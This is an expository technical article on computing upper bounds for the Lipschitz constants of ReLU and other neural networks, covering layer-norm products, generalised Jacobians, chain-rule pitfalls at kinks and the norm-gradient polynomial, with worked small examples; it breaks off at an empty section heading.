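# Computing worst-case gradient norms and adversarial sensitivity bounds for deep neural networks

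## Sensitivity, norms and the simplest bound

A neural network is a function that maps numbers to numbers. Its sensitivity is how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. Sensitivity varies from input to input, and the quantity of interest is usually the worst case, which is the largest change in output per unit of change in input over every input in some region. For more than a decade, researchers in machine learning, optimisation and control have looked for ways to prove an upper bound on it.

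Much of the interest in sensitivity goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel a correctly classified image. They found such a change for every sample on every network they studied, and it was hard to see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. In one of their smaller experiments, a network for handwritten digits misclassified every training image after a targeted change of average size 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, but random noise of size 0.1 left its error rate at 0%. *T-VSS* (2026), a paper on defences, describes models that handle pictures and text together as still highly vulnerable.

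### Networks and their notation

A feedforward network alternates two kinds of step. One multiplies by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. The other applies a fixed function of one variable, the activation σ, to each coordinate separately. With K weight matrices the network is

f(x) = W_K σ( W_{K−1} σ( … σ(W_1 x + b_1) … ) + b_{K−1} ) + b_K.

K is the number of layers, so a two-layer network has one hidden layer. Some authors count only hidden layers, which makes their count one lower. The input dimension d is the number of coordinates of x, and the width n is the number of units in the largest hidden layer.

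The most common activation is ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t). A ReLU unit is on, with slope 1, when its input is positive, and off, with slope 0, when its input is negative. Its slope is undefined at exactly zero. The activation pattern at a network input is the list of which units are on. Smooth activations have a slope everywhere. The slopes of softplus, log(1 + e^t), and tanh lie between 0 and 1. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4; *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects an earlier figure of 1. The maximum slopes of GELU and Swish are about 1.13 and 1.1, so formulas that assume a maximum slope of 1 need adjusting for them.

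The output f(x) will be a single real number. For a classifier, f(x) can be the difference between two of the class scores it computes before picking a label. The sign of this difference shows which of the two classes has the higher score. The label itself won't work because it jumps from "cat" to "dog" with nothing in between, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in guarantees, notes that no function with such jumps can satisfy the condition defined below.

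### Norms and the Lipschitz constant

Whether a change counts as "small" depends on the norm used to measure the size of a vector. Three norms are common. Each has a dual norm, whose value at z is the largest inner product z·y over all vectors y of norm at most 1. Each also defines a matrix norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

| Norm | Size of a vector | Size of (3, −4) | Dual norm | Norm of a matrix |
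|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | sum of absolute values | 7 | l-infinity | largest column sum of absolute values |
| l2 | square root of the sum of squares | 5 | l2 | largest singular value |
| l-infinity | largest absolute value | 4 | l1 | largest row sum of absolute values |

The l-infinity norm is the natural choice when every pixel may change by at most ε, and it is among the most common norms in work on adversarial examples. *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) focuses on it for that reason.

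The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

The Lipschitz constant is global if x and y range over all inputs, and local if they range only over a region. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) gives the general form, in which f may have many outputs and there are separate norms for the input and the output. The function x² has no finite global constant, but its local constant on the interval from −1 to 1 is 2. The self-attention layers of language models also have local constants but no global one over unrestricted inputs.

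For a linear function f(x) = a·x, the Lipschitz constant is the dual norm of a. If a = (3, −4) and each coordinate can change by at most ε, the output rises most when the first coordinate increases by ε and the second decreases by ε. The rise is 7ε, which is ε times the l1 norm of a. A smooth function is approximately linear near each point, so its Lipschitz constant over an open convex region is the supremum of the dual norm of its gradient there. ReLU networks need more care because they are not differentiable everywhere.

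### Why a proof needs an upper bound

Suppose one class leads another by a margin of 1 at some input, and the difference between their scores has Lipschitz constant 2. An input change of size r changes this difference by at most 2r, so the class keeps its lead under every change smaller than 0.5. If we know only that the constant is at most 4, we can still guarantee the lead, but only for changes smaller than 0.25. If we underestimate the constant as 1, we would guarantee the lead for changes up to size 1, and that guarantee may be false.

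Underestimates are what sampling produces. One can evaluate the gradient at many inputs and keep the largest norm, and the true constant is at least that large. How much larger, the sample cannot tell. Consider the two-layer network

h(x) = max(0, 1000x − 500) − max(0, 1000x − 501).

The function is flat except between 0.500 and 0.501, where it climbs from 0 to 1 with slope 1000. A hundred random points between 0 and 1 all miss that interval about nine times in ten, and the estimate is then 0. More points would fix this in one dimension, but they can't cover a region with thousands of input coordinates. The digit experiment, where random noise was harmless but a targeted change was very damaging, suggests that the gaps may contain much larger gradients. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the sampled estimate as insufficient on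 its own and also gives an upper bound. CLEVER, a method by Weng and colleagues that Luo and colleagues review, fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest sampled gradient norms and uses the distribution's upper endpoint as its estimate. This estimate can be above or below the true constant, so it guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound.

Several groups want a true upper bound. In robustness certification, the aim is to give the guarantee just described for as many test images as possible. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this with networks of one to two billion parameters. In a Wasserstein GAN, one network generates images and a second scores them against real ones, and the training objective requires the second to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Control engineers use such bounds to prove properties of every state of a system from computations at finitely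 many states. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses them to verify that a learned energy-like function is positive everywhere away from the target state. A steady decrease in this function would show that the controlled system is stable. *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* (2026) builds stable systems out of networks, and its construction calls for an upper bound that is as tight as possible.

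*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proves that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for two-layer ReLU networks in the l2 norm. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, meaning one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. One can approximate the constant instead, and an upper bound has approximation factor c if it never exceeds c times the true value.

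The usual way to get an upper bound is to solve a relaxation, an easier maximisation problem whose optimum is at least that of the original. Most are linear or semidefinite programs. A linear program optimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. A semidefinite program optimises a linear function of a symmetric matrix, subject to linear constraints and to the condition that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Polynomial-time algorithms solve linear programs exactly and, under mild conditions, semidefinite programs to any desired accuracy, though semidefinite programs become computationally demanding at much smaller problem sizes.

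### Network A

A small example makes all this checkable by hand. Network A is

f(x_1, x_2) = max(0, x_1 + x_2) + max(0, x_1 − x_2).

It has d = 2, n = 2 and two layers. W_1 has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), W_2 is the single row (1, 1), and the biases are zero.

Network A's l-infinity Lipschitz constant is 2. Each ReLU takes the larger of 0 and its input, so f(x) is the largest of four linear functions, one per activation pattern: 0, x_1 + x_2, x_1 − x_2 and 2x_1. Their coefficient vectors, (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0), have l1 norms 0, 2, 2 and 2. Each function therefore changes by at most twice the size of the input change, and so does their maximum, which means the constant is at most 2. It is also at least 2, because moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0), a change of size 1, raises f from 0 to 2. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) uses essentially this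 argument in the l2 norm for any sum of ReLUs with positive output weights. For Network A, it gives the l2 length of the longest coefficient vector, (2, 0), which is again 2.

### Multiplying the layers

The simplest upper bound does without activation patterns altogether. Take two inputs and follow the difference between them through the network. Multiplying by W_k stretches it by at most ‖W_k‖. Adding the bias leaves it alone, since both inputs receive the same bias. An activation with slope at most 1 in absolute value cannot increase the gap in any coordinate, and so cannot increase its norm. Chaining the steps gives

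L(f) ≤ ‖W_1‖ · ‖W_2‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

Szegedy and colleagues already used this bound in the l2 norm. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) derives the layer constants for all three norms. The bound takes little computation, just one norm per layer, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the l2 version arguably the most popular bound for large networks.

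For Network A in the l-infinity norm, both rows of W_1 and the single row of W_2 have absolute sum 2, so the bound is 2 × 2 = 4, twice the true constant.

The missing factor arises because the product counts the maximum stretch of both layers, but no input change achieves both. The first layer can double a change, turning (1, 1) into (2, 0) and (1, −1) into (0, 2). The second layer adds its two inputs, so it doubles a change only when both inputs change by the same full amount, and no input change of size 1 produces (2, 2). In the l2 norm, both matrices have norm √2, and their product, 2, is exact for the same network. This is because W_1 stretches every direction equally, including the one it maps to the direction W_2 stretches most.

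The mismatches multiply with depth. Scaman and Virmaux quantify this in an idealised case where each matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random and independent from layer to layer. Let u be the unit vector that dominates the output of one layer and v the unit vector to which the next layer is most sensitive. The activation in between multiplies each coordinate by a slope between 0 and 1. The inner product is largest when the slope is 1 for coordinates where u and v agree in sign and 0 for the rest, and this maximum tends to 1/π as the width grows. (For two independent standard normal variables the mean absolute product is 2/π, and half the coordinates agree in sign.) Each activation layer therefore makes the product bound too high by a factor of about π. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers, so its bound is too high by a factor of about π⁴,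 or nearly 100. Trained layers are not random and seldom have a single dominant direction, and Scaman and Virmaux present the figure as the best improvement one could hope for from correcting the alignment.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes several reasons besides misalignment that the product bound can be loose. The first is a unit that can never switch on. If y = max(0, 1000x) and z = max(0, −1000y), then z is always 0 and so is its Lipschitz constant, but the product is a million. The bound also ignores biases, which can change the true constant. The network h above has a product bound of 2000 in the l-infinity norm and a true constant of 1000. Giving its two units the same bias makes h identically zero, but the bound is still 2000.

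The bound also depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying the first row of W_1 in Network A by 10 and dividing the matching output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the layer norms become 20 and 1.1 and the bound rises from 4 to 22. One can instead search for the scaling with the smallest product of layer norms. Kuang and colleagues did this for a three-layer digit classifier and lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in half a minute. The search doesn't help on Network A, because 4 is already the minimum over all such rescalings.

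For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues list bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4 for the eight weight layers. Their product is about 793,000, before allowing for the normalisation steps between layers. Szegedy and colleagues note that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds that gradients near a given input may be far smaller than a global bound suggests. The product cannot reflect this. In Network A, for example, both units are off on the quarter of the plane where x_1 < −|x_2|, so the local constant there is 0, but the product is 4 everywhere.

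The product bound can still be useful if the network is trained with it in mind. Hu and colleagues use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve l2 length in every direction, so the layer norms are all 1 and their product cannot grow with depth. Kuang and colleagues replaced ReLU with paired sine and cosine activations, trained under a limit on the product, and got lower classification loss than methods based on semidefinite programming at most of the limits they tested. But both methods apply only to building new networks. For an ordinary network that is already trained, a useful bound has to account for how the layers act together.

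## When the largest gradient norm equals the Lipschitz constant

The gradient of a network at an input combines all the weight matrices with the slopes of the units at that input, so its norm reflects how the layers act together there. The link between this norm and the Lipschitz constant, stated earlier for smooth functions, still needs a proof and an extension to ReLU networks. At a kink, the formula that software uses to compute gradients can return a wrong value. Many methods for bounding the Lipschitz constant begin by maximising the norm given by this formula over the inputs, so it matters whether that maximum equals the constant.

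### Smooth functions

Let X be an open convex set of inputs, and let f be a differentiable real-valued function on X with a finite Lipschitz constant L. Write ‖·‖ for the norm that measures input changes and ‖·‖_dual for its dual. Latorre and colleagues take the following theorem as the starting point for their bounds:

L = M, where M is the supremum of ‖∇f(x)‖_dual over x in X.

To see that L is at most M, take two inputs x and y in X and let h = y − x. As t goes from 0 to 1, the point x + th moves along the segment from x to y, and f changes at the rate ∇f(x + th)·h. Hence

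f(y) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + th)·h dt.

The inner product is at most M‖h‖ in absolute value, by the definition of the dual norm. Its integral over an interval of length 1 has the same bound, so |f(y) − f(x)| ≤ M‖y − x‖.

To show that L ≥ M, let z be any point in X and let v be a direction of norm 1 for which ∇f(z)·v = ‖∇f(z)‖_dual. Since X is open, z + tv lies in X for small positive t. The change f(z + tv) − f(z) equals t‖∇f(z)‖_dual plus an error that shrinks faster than t. This change is at most Lt because the step from z to z + tv has length t. Dividing by t and letting t go to zero gives L ≥ ‖∇f(z)‖_dual. This holds for every z in X, so L ≥ M.

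Sometimes no input attains the supremum. Softplus, for example, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope is always below 1 and approaches 1 only as the input grows.

Only the first half of the proof uses convexity. M covers the gradients inside X, so the segment from x to y has to stay inside X. Consider the two-layer network

s(x) = max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 2),

which is 0 up to x = 1, climbs to 1 at x = 2 and stays there. Let X consist of the two intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, without their endpoints. The gradient is 0 throughout X, so M = 0. But an input just below 1 and an input just above 2 are little more than 1 apart, and their outputs differ by 1. The Lipschitz constant of s on X is therefore 1. Balls and boxes are convex, so the usual regions cause no trouble, but a union of small balls around several test images would. On such a set the largest gradient norm is still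 a lower bound, because the second half of the proof needs only openness.

### Clarke's generalised Jacobian

By Rademacher's theorem, a function with a finite Lipschitz constant is differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume. In 1975 Frank Clarke published a way to extend the derivative to the points in that set. The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its first partial derivatives, with one row per output. Clarke's generalised Jacobian at x is the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of every limit of Jacobians along sequences of differentiable points that converge to x.

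For a single ReLU at zero, the nearby slopes are 0 and 1, so the generalised Jacobian is the whole interval from 0 to 1. In Network A, all four linear pieces meet at the origin, and the generalised Jacobian there is the square whose corners are their gradients, (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0). The largest l1 norm in the square is 2, which equals the network's l-infinity Lipschitz constant.

Jordan and Dimakis prove that this agreement is general. Their function may have kinks and any number of outputs, and it may use any norm α on the inputs and any norm β on the outputs. Its Lipschitz constant is

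L = sup ‖G‖ over all G in the generalised Jacobians at points of X,

where ‖G‖ is the largest β-norm of Gv over all v with α-norm at most 1. With one output, ‖G‖ is the dual norm of the single row, and the formula for smooth functions returns. Jordan and Dimakis state the theorem for any open set, but their proof also follows the segment from x to y, and the network s on its two intervals is a counterexample. X has to be convex here too.

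Points where f is not differentiable do not change this supremum. A norm is convex, so its largest value over a convex hull occurs at an extreme point, and each extreme point here is a limit of Jacobians at differentiable points. *LipBaB* (2021) relies on the same observation to compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network. The argument also covers functions with several outputs, because for given x and y one can choose a vector c of dual β-norm 1 such that c·(f(y) − f(x)) equals the β-norm of f(y) − f(x), and then work with the scalar function c·f.

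The harder case is when the segment from x to y lies entirely within the kinks. In Network A, the second unit's input x_1 − x_2 is zero all the way from (1, 1) to (2, 2), so f has no gradient to integrate anywhere on that segment. The kinks have zero volume, but they can still contain a whole segment, because a segment also has zero volume. Jordan and Dimakis pass to nearby differentiable points, and Fubini's theorem gives a way to do this. Because the kinks have zero volume, almost every parallel copy of the segment meets them in a set of zero length, so the integral argument works on such a copy. These copies can be arbitrarily close to the original, and f is continuous, so the inequality also holds for the original segment. In the example, shifting the segment slightly down puts it in a region with gradient (2, 0), and shifting it slightly up puts it in one with gradient (1, 1). Both gradients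 have inner product 2 with the direction (1, 1), and f rises by 2 along the segment.

### The largest gradient over linear regions

ReLU networks can do without this measure theory. Such a network is continuous, and finitely many polyhedra, its linear regions, fill the input space so that on each region C the network has the form f(x) = a_C·x + b_C. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give an elementary proof that

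L = max over all regions C of ‖a_C‖_dual.

Let M again denote the right-hand side. Starting inside a region where the gradient norm is largest, a small step in the direction of fastest change shows that L ≥ M. To show that L ≤ M, let h = y − x and let 0 = t_0 < t_1 < … < t_k = 1 mark where the segment from x to y passes from one region to the next. On the j-th stretch, f changes by (t_j − t_{j−1}) a_j·h, which is at most (t_j − t_{j−1}) M‖h‖ in absolute value. The differences t_j − t_{j−1} sum to 1, so the total change is at most M‖h‖. The bound also holds for a stretch that runs along a boundary between regions, because f is continuous and the formulas of both neighbours hold there.

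On the line segment from (−2, 1) to (2, 1), both units of Network A are off until x_1 = −1, and f stays at 0. Then the first unit switches on, the gradient becomes (1, 1), and f rises by 2 as x_1 goes from −1 to 1. Beyond x_1 = 1, both units are on, the gradient is (2, 0), and f rises by another 2. The total rise is 4 over a distance of 4, while the theorem's upper bound is 8.

There are finitely many regions, so at least one attains the largest gradient norm. For a local constant on a convex set, only the regions that overlap the set's interior count. By the theorem, listing the regions and comparing their gradient norms gives the exact constant, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the input dimension.

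### Where the chain rule goes wrong

In practice the gradient comes from the chain rule. For a network with K layers, the formula is

v = W_1ᵀ D_1 W_2ᵀ D_2 … D_{K−1} W_Kᵀ,

where D_k is the diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of the units in hidden layer k. Backpropagation is an efficient way to evaluate this product. When a unit's input is exactly zero, the software has to assign it a slope, and PyTorch and TensorFlow assign 0.

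Jordan and Dimakis show with a one-dimensional example that this can go wrong:

I(x) = 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

For positive x this is 2x − x, and for negative x it is 2x + (−x), so I is the identity function, with slope 1 everywhere. At x = 0 both units have input zero. If the software assigns them slopes s_1 and s_2, the chain rule returns 2 − s_1 − s_2, where the second minus sign comes from the −x inside the last term. With both slopes set to 0, the chain rule returns 2.

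At every input near zero, exactly one of the two units is on, and either way the slope is 2 − 1 = 1. Setting both slopes to 0 gives the activation pattern in which both units are off, and no input nearby has that pattern.

One wrong value at one point is harmless for sampling, since a random input almost never lands on it. But a maximisation over all inputs will select x = 0 because the value there is the largest, and it will return 2 for a function whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

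The chain rule can also return a slope that is too small. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) writes the identity as max(0, x) − max(0, −x). For this expression, the chain rule returns s_1 + s_2 at zero, which is 0 under the usual convention. The maximum is still correct because the chain rule returns the correct slope of 1 at every other input.

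### General position

Jordan and Dimakis give a condition that rules out such errors. They define a unit's ReLU kernel as the set of network inputs at which the unit's own input is zero. A kernel is normally a hyperplane in the first hidden layer and a hyperplane with bends in later layers. A network with d inputs is in general position if the kernels of any j units intersect in finitely many flat pieces of dimension d − j. This means that no point may lie on more than d kernels. In the plane, for example, two kernels may cross at points but may not share a line.

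Network A satisfies the condition because its kernels are the lines x_1 = −x_2 and x_1 = x_2, which cross at the origin. Network I does not, because d = 1 and two kernels share the point 0.

General position makes every choice of slopes valid. Jordan and Dimakis prove by induction that if an input lies on exactly k kernels, 2^k linear regions meet there, one for each way of switching the k units on or off. Each additional kernel cuts through all the regions around the point, so it doubles their number. (At x = 0 the network I has k = 2 but only two regions.) If the software assigns each slope a value of 0 or 1, it therefore returns the gradient of a region that touches the input. If it assigns slopes between 0 and 1, it returns a weighted average of those gradients, because the chain-rule product is linear in each slope separately. Jordan and Dimakis state that the set of possible chain-rule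 outputs equals the generalised Jacobian. In deeper networks that set need not be convex, and their proof then shows only that the two sets have the same convex hull. The largest norm over a set equals the largest norm over its convex hull, so the maximum of the chain-rule formula is still exactly the Lipschitz constant.

They also prove that networks outside general position have zero volume in the space of all weights and biases. The proof builds the network one unit at a time. The kernels already present intersect in finitely many flat pieces, and a new unit breaks general position only if its kernel contains one of these pieces entirely. For fixed weights, that happens for only finitely many values of the new unit's bias.

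This argument depends on the biases being free to vary, so it does not cover networks without biases. In such a network, every unit's input is zero at x = 0, so all the kernels meet there. General position therefore fails when the network has more hidden units than inputs. Latorre and colleagues define their networks without biases.

Perturbing an exceptional network's parameters does not repair it, because even a small perturbation can change the Lipschitz constant. If we replace the last term of I with max(0, −x − 0.01), the new network is in general position and the chain rule is correct. But both units are off between −0.01 and 0, where the slope is 2, so the Lipschitz constant has doubled.

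### An upper bound without general position

Without general position, the maximum of the chain-rule formula can overestimate the Lipschitz constant but cannot underestimate it. In *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020) allow each slope at zero to be either 0 or 1 and take the supremum of the dual norm of the resulting vector over all such choices and all inputs in a convex set. They prove that f changes by at most this supremum times the size of the input change. Their proof uses conservative fields, from *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019). These substitutes for the gradient may contain wrong vectors at some points but still give the correct rate of change at almost every moment along any reasonable curve.

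A more elementary argument works for ReLU networks and straight segments. Along the segment from x to y, each unit's input is a piecewise-linear function of position. At all but finitely many positions, the input is either nonzero or constantly zero on a surrounding stretch. Where it is nonzero, the unit's slope is unambiguous. Where it is constantly zero, the chain rule multiplies the assigned slope by zero, so the choice of slope doesn't affect the rate of change along the segment. The formula therefore gives the correct rate of change except at finitely many positions, and integrating it gives the bound. On the segment from (1, 1) to (2, 2) in Network A, the chain rule returns (1, 1) + s(1, −1), where s is the slope the software assigns to the second unit. The inner product of this vector with the direction (1, 1) is 2 for every s.

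The same reasoning covers any fixed convention, including a slope of 0. An exact version needs no condition on the weights. Dirksen and colleagues show that the chain rule returns the true gradient at almost every input of any ReLU network, and the supremum of its norm over those inputs alone is the Lipschitz constant. The two ways of writing the identity function, whose constant is 1, show how the versions differ.

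| Supremum of the chain-rule norm over | 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x) | max(0, x) − max(0, −x) | Guarantee for ReLU networks on an open convex set |
|---|---|---|---|
| inputs where it equals the true gradient | 1 | 1 | exact |
| all inputs, with slope 0 at zero | 2 | 1 | never too low; exact in general position |
| all inputs, with slope 0 or 1 at zero | 2 | 2 | never too low; exact in general position |

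Optimisation solvers cannot use the first row because they work with constraints such as "at least zero", which include the boundary. The mixed-integer method of Jordan and Dimakis therefore allows both slopes at zero, and it needs the network to be in general position to be exact. Otherwise, its answer is still an upper bound, by the lemma of Chen and colleagues. An upper bound is enough for relaxations, because they replace the slopes with free variables, which can raise the maximum but never lower it.

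All this depends on ReLU being a function of one variable. Chen and colleagues warn that the chain rule can fail for compositions of nonsmooth functions in general, including those with max pooling, which outputs the largest of several numbers. Let F(x) = (x, x) and let P(y_1, y_2) be the larger of y_1 and y_2, so that P(F(x)) = x. Suppose a program uses the correct gradient of P wherever y_1 and y_2 differ, which is almost everywhere in the plane, and returns (0, 0) where they are equal. Every output of F has y_1 = y_2, so the chain rule returns 0 for every x, giving a supposed upper bound of 0 for a function with slope 1. A program gets the correct slope if it instead assigns ties a weighted average of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the gradients on either side of the line y_1 = y_2.

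## The gradient norm as a polynomial over a box

For a ReLU network, the largest norm that the chain rule returns is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and usually equals it. Finding this norm means searching over inputs, which is awkward because the input determines which units in the first hidden layer are on, their outputs help determine which units in the second are on, and so on through the network. Many methods avoid this by ignoring the input and letting every unit's slope vary freely. This can only raise the maximum, so the result is still an upper bound, and the function to maximise becomes a polynomial in the slopes.

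### Deriving the polynomial

Suppose the activation's slope always lies between 0 and 1, as it does for ReLU. In the chain-rule product W_1ᵀ D_1 W_2ᵀ … D_{K−1} W_Kᵀ, the weights are fixed, so x affects the gradient only through the slopes on the diagonals of the matrices D_k.

Now give every hidden unit its own variable, free to take any value from 0 to 1. Let u_k be the vector of these variables for hidden layer k, and let Diag(u_k) be the diagonal matrix with u_k on its diagonal. The true slopes at any input are among the allowed values, so for every x

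‖∇f(x)‖_dual ≤ max over u of ‖W_1ᵀ Diag(u_1) W_2ᵀ … Diag(u_{K−1}) W_Kᵀ‖_dual.

The right-hand side no longer contains x. The dual norm in it is itself a maximum, namely the largest inner product with any vector t of norm at most 1. Here t is the direction in which the input changes. Writing the norm this way leaves a single function to maximise over t and u together:

p(t, u) = tᵀ W_1ᵀ Diag(u_1) W_2ᵀ … Diag(u_{K−1}) W_Kᵀ.

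Latorre and colleagues call p the norm-gradient polynomial of the network. When the l-infinity norm measures input changes, each coordinate of t lies between −1 and 1, so the variables together range over a box. The maximum of p over this box is the box bound.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, derived the two-layer case of this bound and pointed out that it may be loose, because some choices of slopes may not correspond to any input. Scaman and Virmaux gave the l2 version for any depth. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, call the same quantity the formal global Lipschitz constant. They define it as the largest dual norm of the chain-rule product when every slope ranges independently over an interval [a, b] that contains all the activation's slopes. They note that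 most work on global Lipschitz constants studies this quantity rather than the true constant.

The box bound is hard to compute, so most methods relax the problem further and return a larger bound. The error in that bound has two parts, the gap between the true constant and the box bound and the gap between the box bound and the relaxed bound. A better relaxation can remove only the second gap.

### Why the maximum is at a corner

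Multiplying out the product for a three-layer network gives

p(t, u) = Σ t_i · (W_1)_{ji} · u_{1,j} · (W_2)_{kj} · u_{2,k} · (W_3)_k,

where the sum runs over every input coordinate i, every unit j in the first hidden layer and every unit k in the second. Each term corresponds to one path through the network, from an input coordinate through one unit per hidden layer to the output. Its coefficient is the product of the weights along the path. A path in a K-layer network contributes one coordinate of t and K − 1 slopes, so p has degree K.

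A network can have a great many paths. One that Latorre and colleagues tested takes MNIST images (handwritten digits of 784 pixels) and has hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. With no weights removed, it has 784 × 300 × 100 paths, about 23.5 million. Evaluating p at a given point still takes little computation, because the matrix product gives the value without listing the paths. The number of paths is a problem for methods that handle the coefficients one by one.

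The path formula also removes one defect of the product of layer norms. The rescaling that raised Network A's product bound leaves every path's coefficient unchanged, so it does not affect the box bound.

No path visits the same unit twice, so p contains no squares or higher powers of any variable. If we fix all the variables except one, p is linear in that one, and a linear function on an interval reaches its maximum at an endpoint. We can therefore start from any maximiser and move the variables to endpoints one at a time without lowering p. We end at a corner of the box, where every t_i is −1 or 1 and every slope is 0 or 1.

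The slopes at a corner form an activation pattern, so the box bound of a ReLU network is the largest gradient norm over all activation patterns, including those that no input produces. *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2019) proves more generally that a function that is convex in each variable separately has the same supremum over a box as over its corners. Any norm of the chain-rule product is such a function, so checking slopes of 0 and 1 is enough.

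With N hidden units there are 2^N patterns. For each pattern, the best t_i is the sign of the gradient's i-th coordinate, so t doesn't need a separate search. Wang and colleagues enumerated the patterns of two-layer digit classifiers. This took less than 0.1 seconds with 8 hidden units and 4.8 seconds with 16. It was infeasible with 64 units, which have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ patterns.

Scaman and Virmaux split the l2 problem into one smaller maximisation per hidden layer. They factor each weight matrix and share the factors between the hidden layers on either side. The product of the separate maxima is at least the box bound, and enumeration can find each maximum if no layer has more than about 20 units. For wider layers their method, SeqLip, uses gradient ascent, which may stop below the maximum, so the result is an estimate with no guarantee.

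### Network A, Network B and a network that is always zero

For Network A, max(0, x_1 + x_2) + max(0, x_1 − x_2), the polynomial is

p = t_1(u_1 + u_2) + t_2(u_1 − u_2) = u_1(t_1 + t_2) + u_2(t_1 − t_2).

Since u_1 and u_2 are at most 1, p is at most |t_1 + t_2| + |t_1 − t_2|. This sum equals twice the larger of |t_1| and |t_2|, so it is at most 2. The corner t = (1, 1), u = (1, 1) attains this value, so the box bound is 2, which is the true constant.

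Network B is

g(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x − 1).

The first unit is on when x > 0 and the second when x < −1. To the right of 0 the function is x, between −1 and 0 it is 0, and to the left of −1 it is x + 1. Its slope is therefore 0 or 1 everywhere, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. The second unit has weight −1 on the way in and −1 on the way out, so its path has coefficient +1 and the polynomial is

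p = t(u_1 + u_2).

This is largest at t = u_1 = u_2 = 1, where it equals 2. The box bound is twice the true constant because the two units are never both on.

This happens because of the signs of the output weights. Fix a direction t in a two-layer network. A unit with incoming weights w_j and output weight v_j adds u_j v_j (w_j·t) to p, so the maximisation turns it on when v_j (w_j·t) is positive. Among the units it turns on, those with positive v_j have inputs that rise along t, so they are on far enough in that direction, while those with negative v_j have inputs that fall along t, so they are on far enough in the opposite direction. The maximisation may therefore combine two groups of units that, in Network B, are never on at the same input.

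Whether the two units are ever on at the same time depends on the biases, which p does not contain. If we change the second bias from −1 to 1, the network becomes max(0, x) − max(0, 1 − x). Both units are now on between 0 and 1, the slope there is 2, and the same polynomial gives the exact answer. A suitable choice of biases can make any activation pattern occur in any ReLU network. At x = 0, we can go through the layers in order and give each unit a positive or negative bias large enough to turn it on or off. The box bound is therefore the largest Lipschitz constant of any ReLU network with the given weight matrices. Wang and colleagues remark that finding the constant of one particular network requires the biases. Chen and colleagues include them through extra polynomial constraints that tie each slope to the sign of its unit's input, and they describe the version with free slopes as "a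 lot coarser".

The box bound can exceed the true constant by any factor. The network max(0, x) − max(0, x) is always 0, so its constant is 0. Its polynomial is t(u_1 − u_2), which equals 1 when the first unit is on and the second is off. No input produces that pattern, because both units have the same input. The ratio of the box bound to the true constant is therefore infinite. If the second unit's output weight is −0.999 instead, the function is 0.001 · max(0, x) and its constant is 0.001. The box bound is still 1, so the ratio is 1000.

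| Network | Norm-gradient polynomial | Lipschitz constant | Box bound | Product of layer norms (l-infinity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | t_1(u_1 + u_2) + t_2(u_1 − u_2) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| max(0, 1000x − 500) − max(0, 1000x − 501) | 1000t(u_1 − u_2) | 1000 | 1000 | 2000 |
| B | t(u_1 + u_2) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B with second bias 1 | t(u_1 + u_2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| max(0, x) − max(0, x) | t(u_1 − u_2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
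| max(0, −1000 · max(0, 1000x)) | −1,000,000 t u_1 u_2 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The box bound never exceeds the product of the layer norms, because a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1 cannot lengthen a vector in any of the three norms. Combettes and Pesquet compared the two bounds in the l2 norm on 1,000 random three-layer networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 units, and 3 outputs. The box bound averaged 45% of the product and was 24% at its lowest.

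### When the box bound is exact

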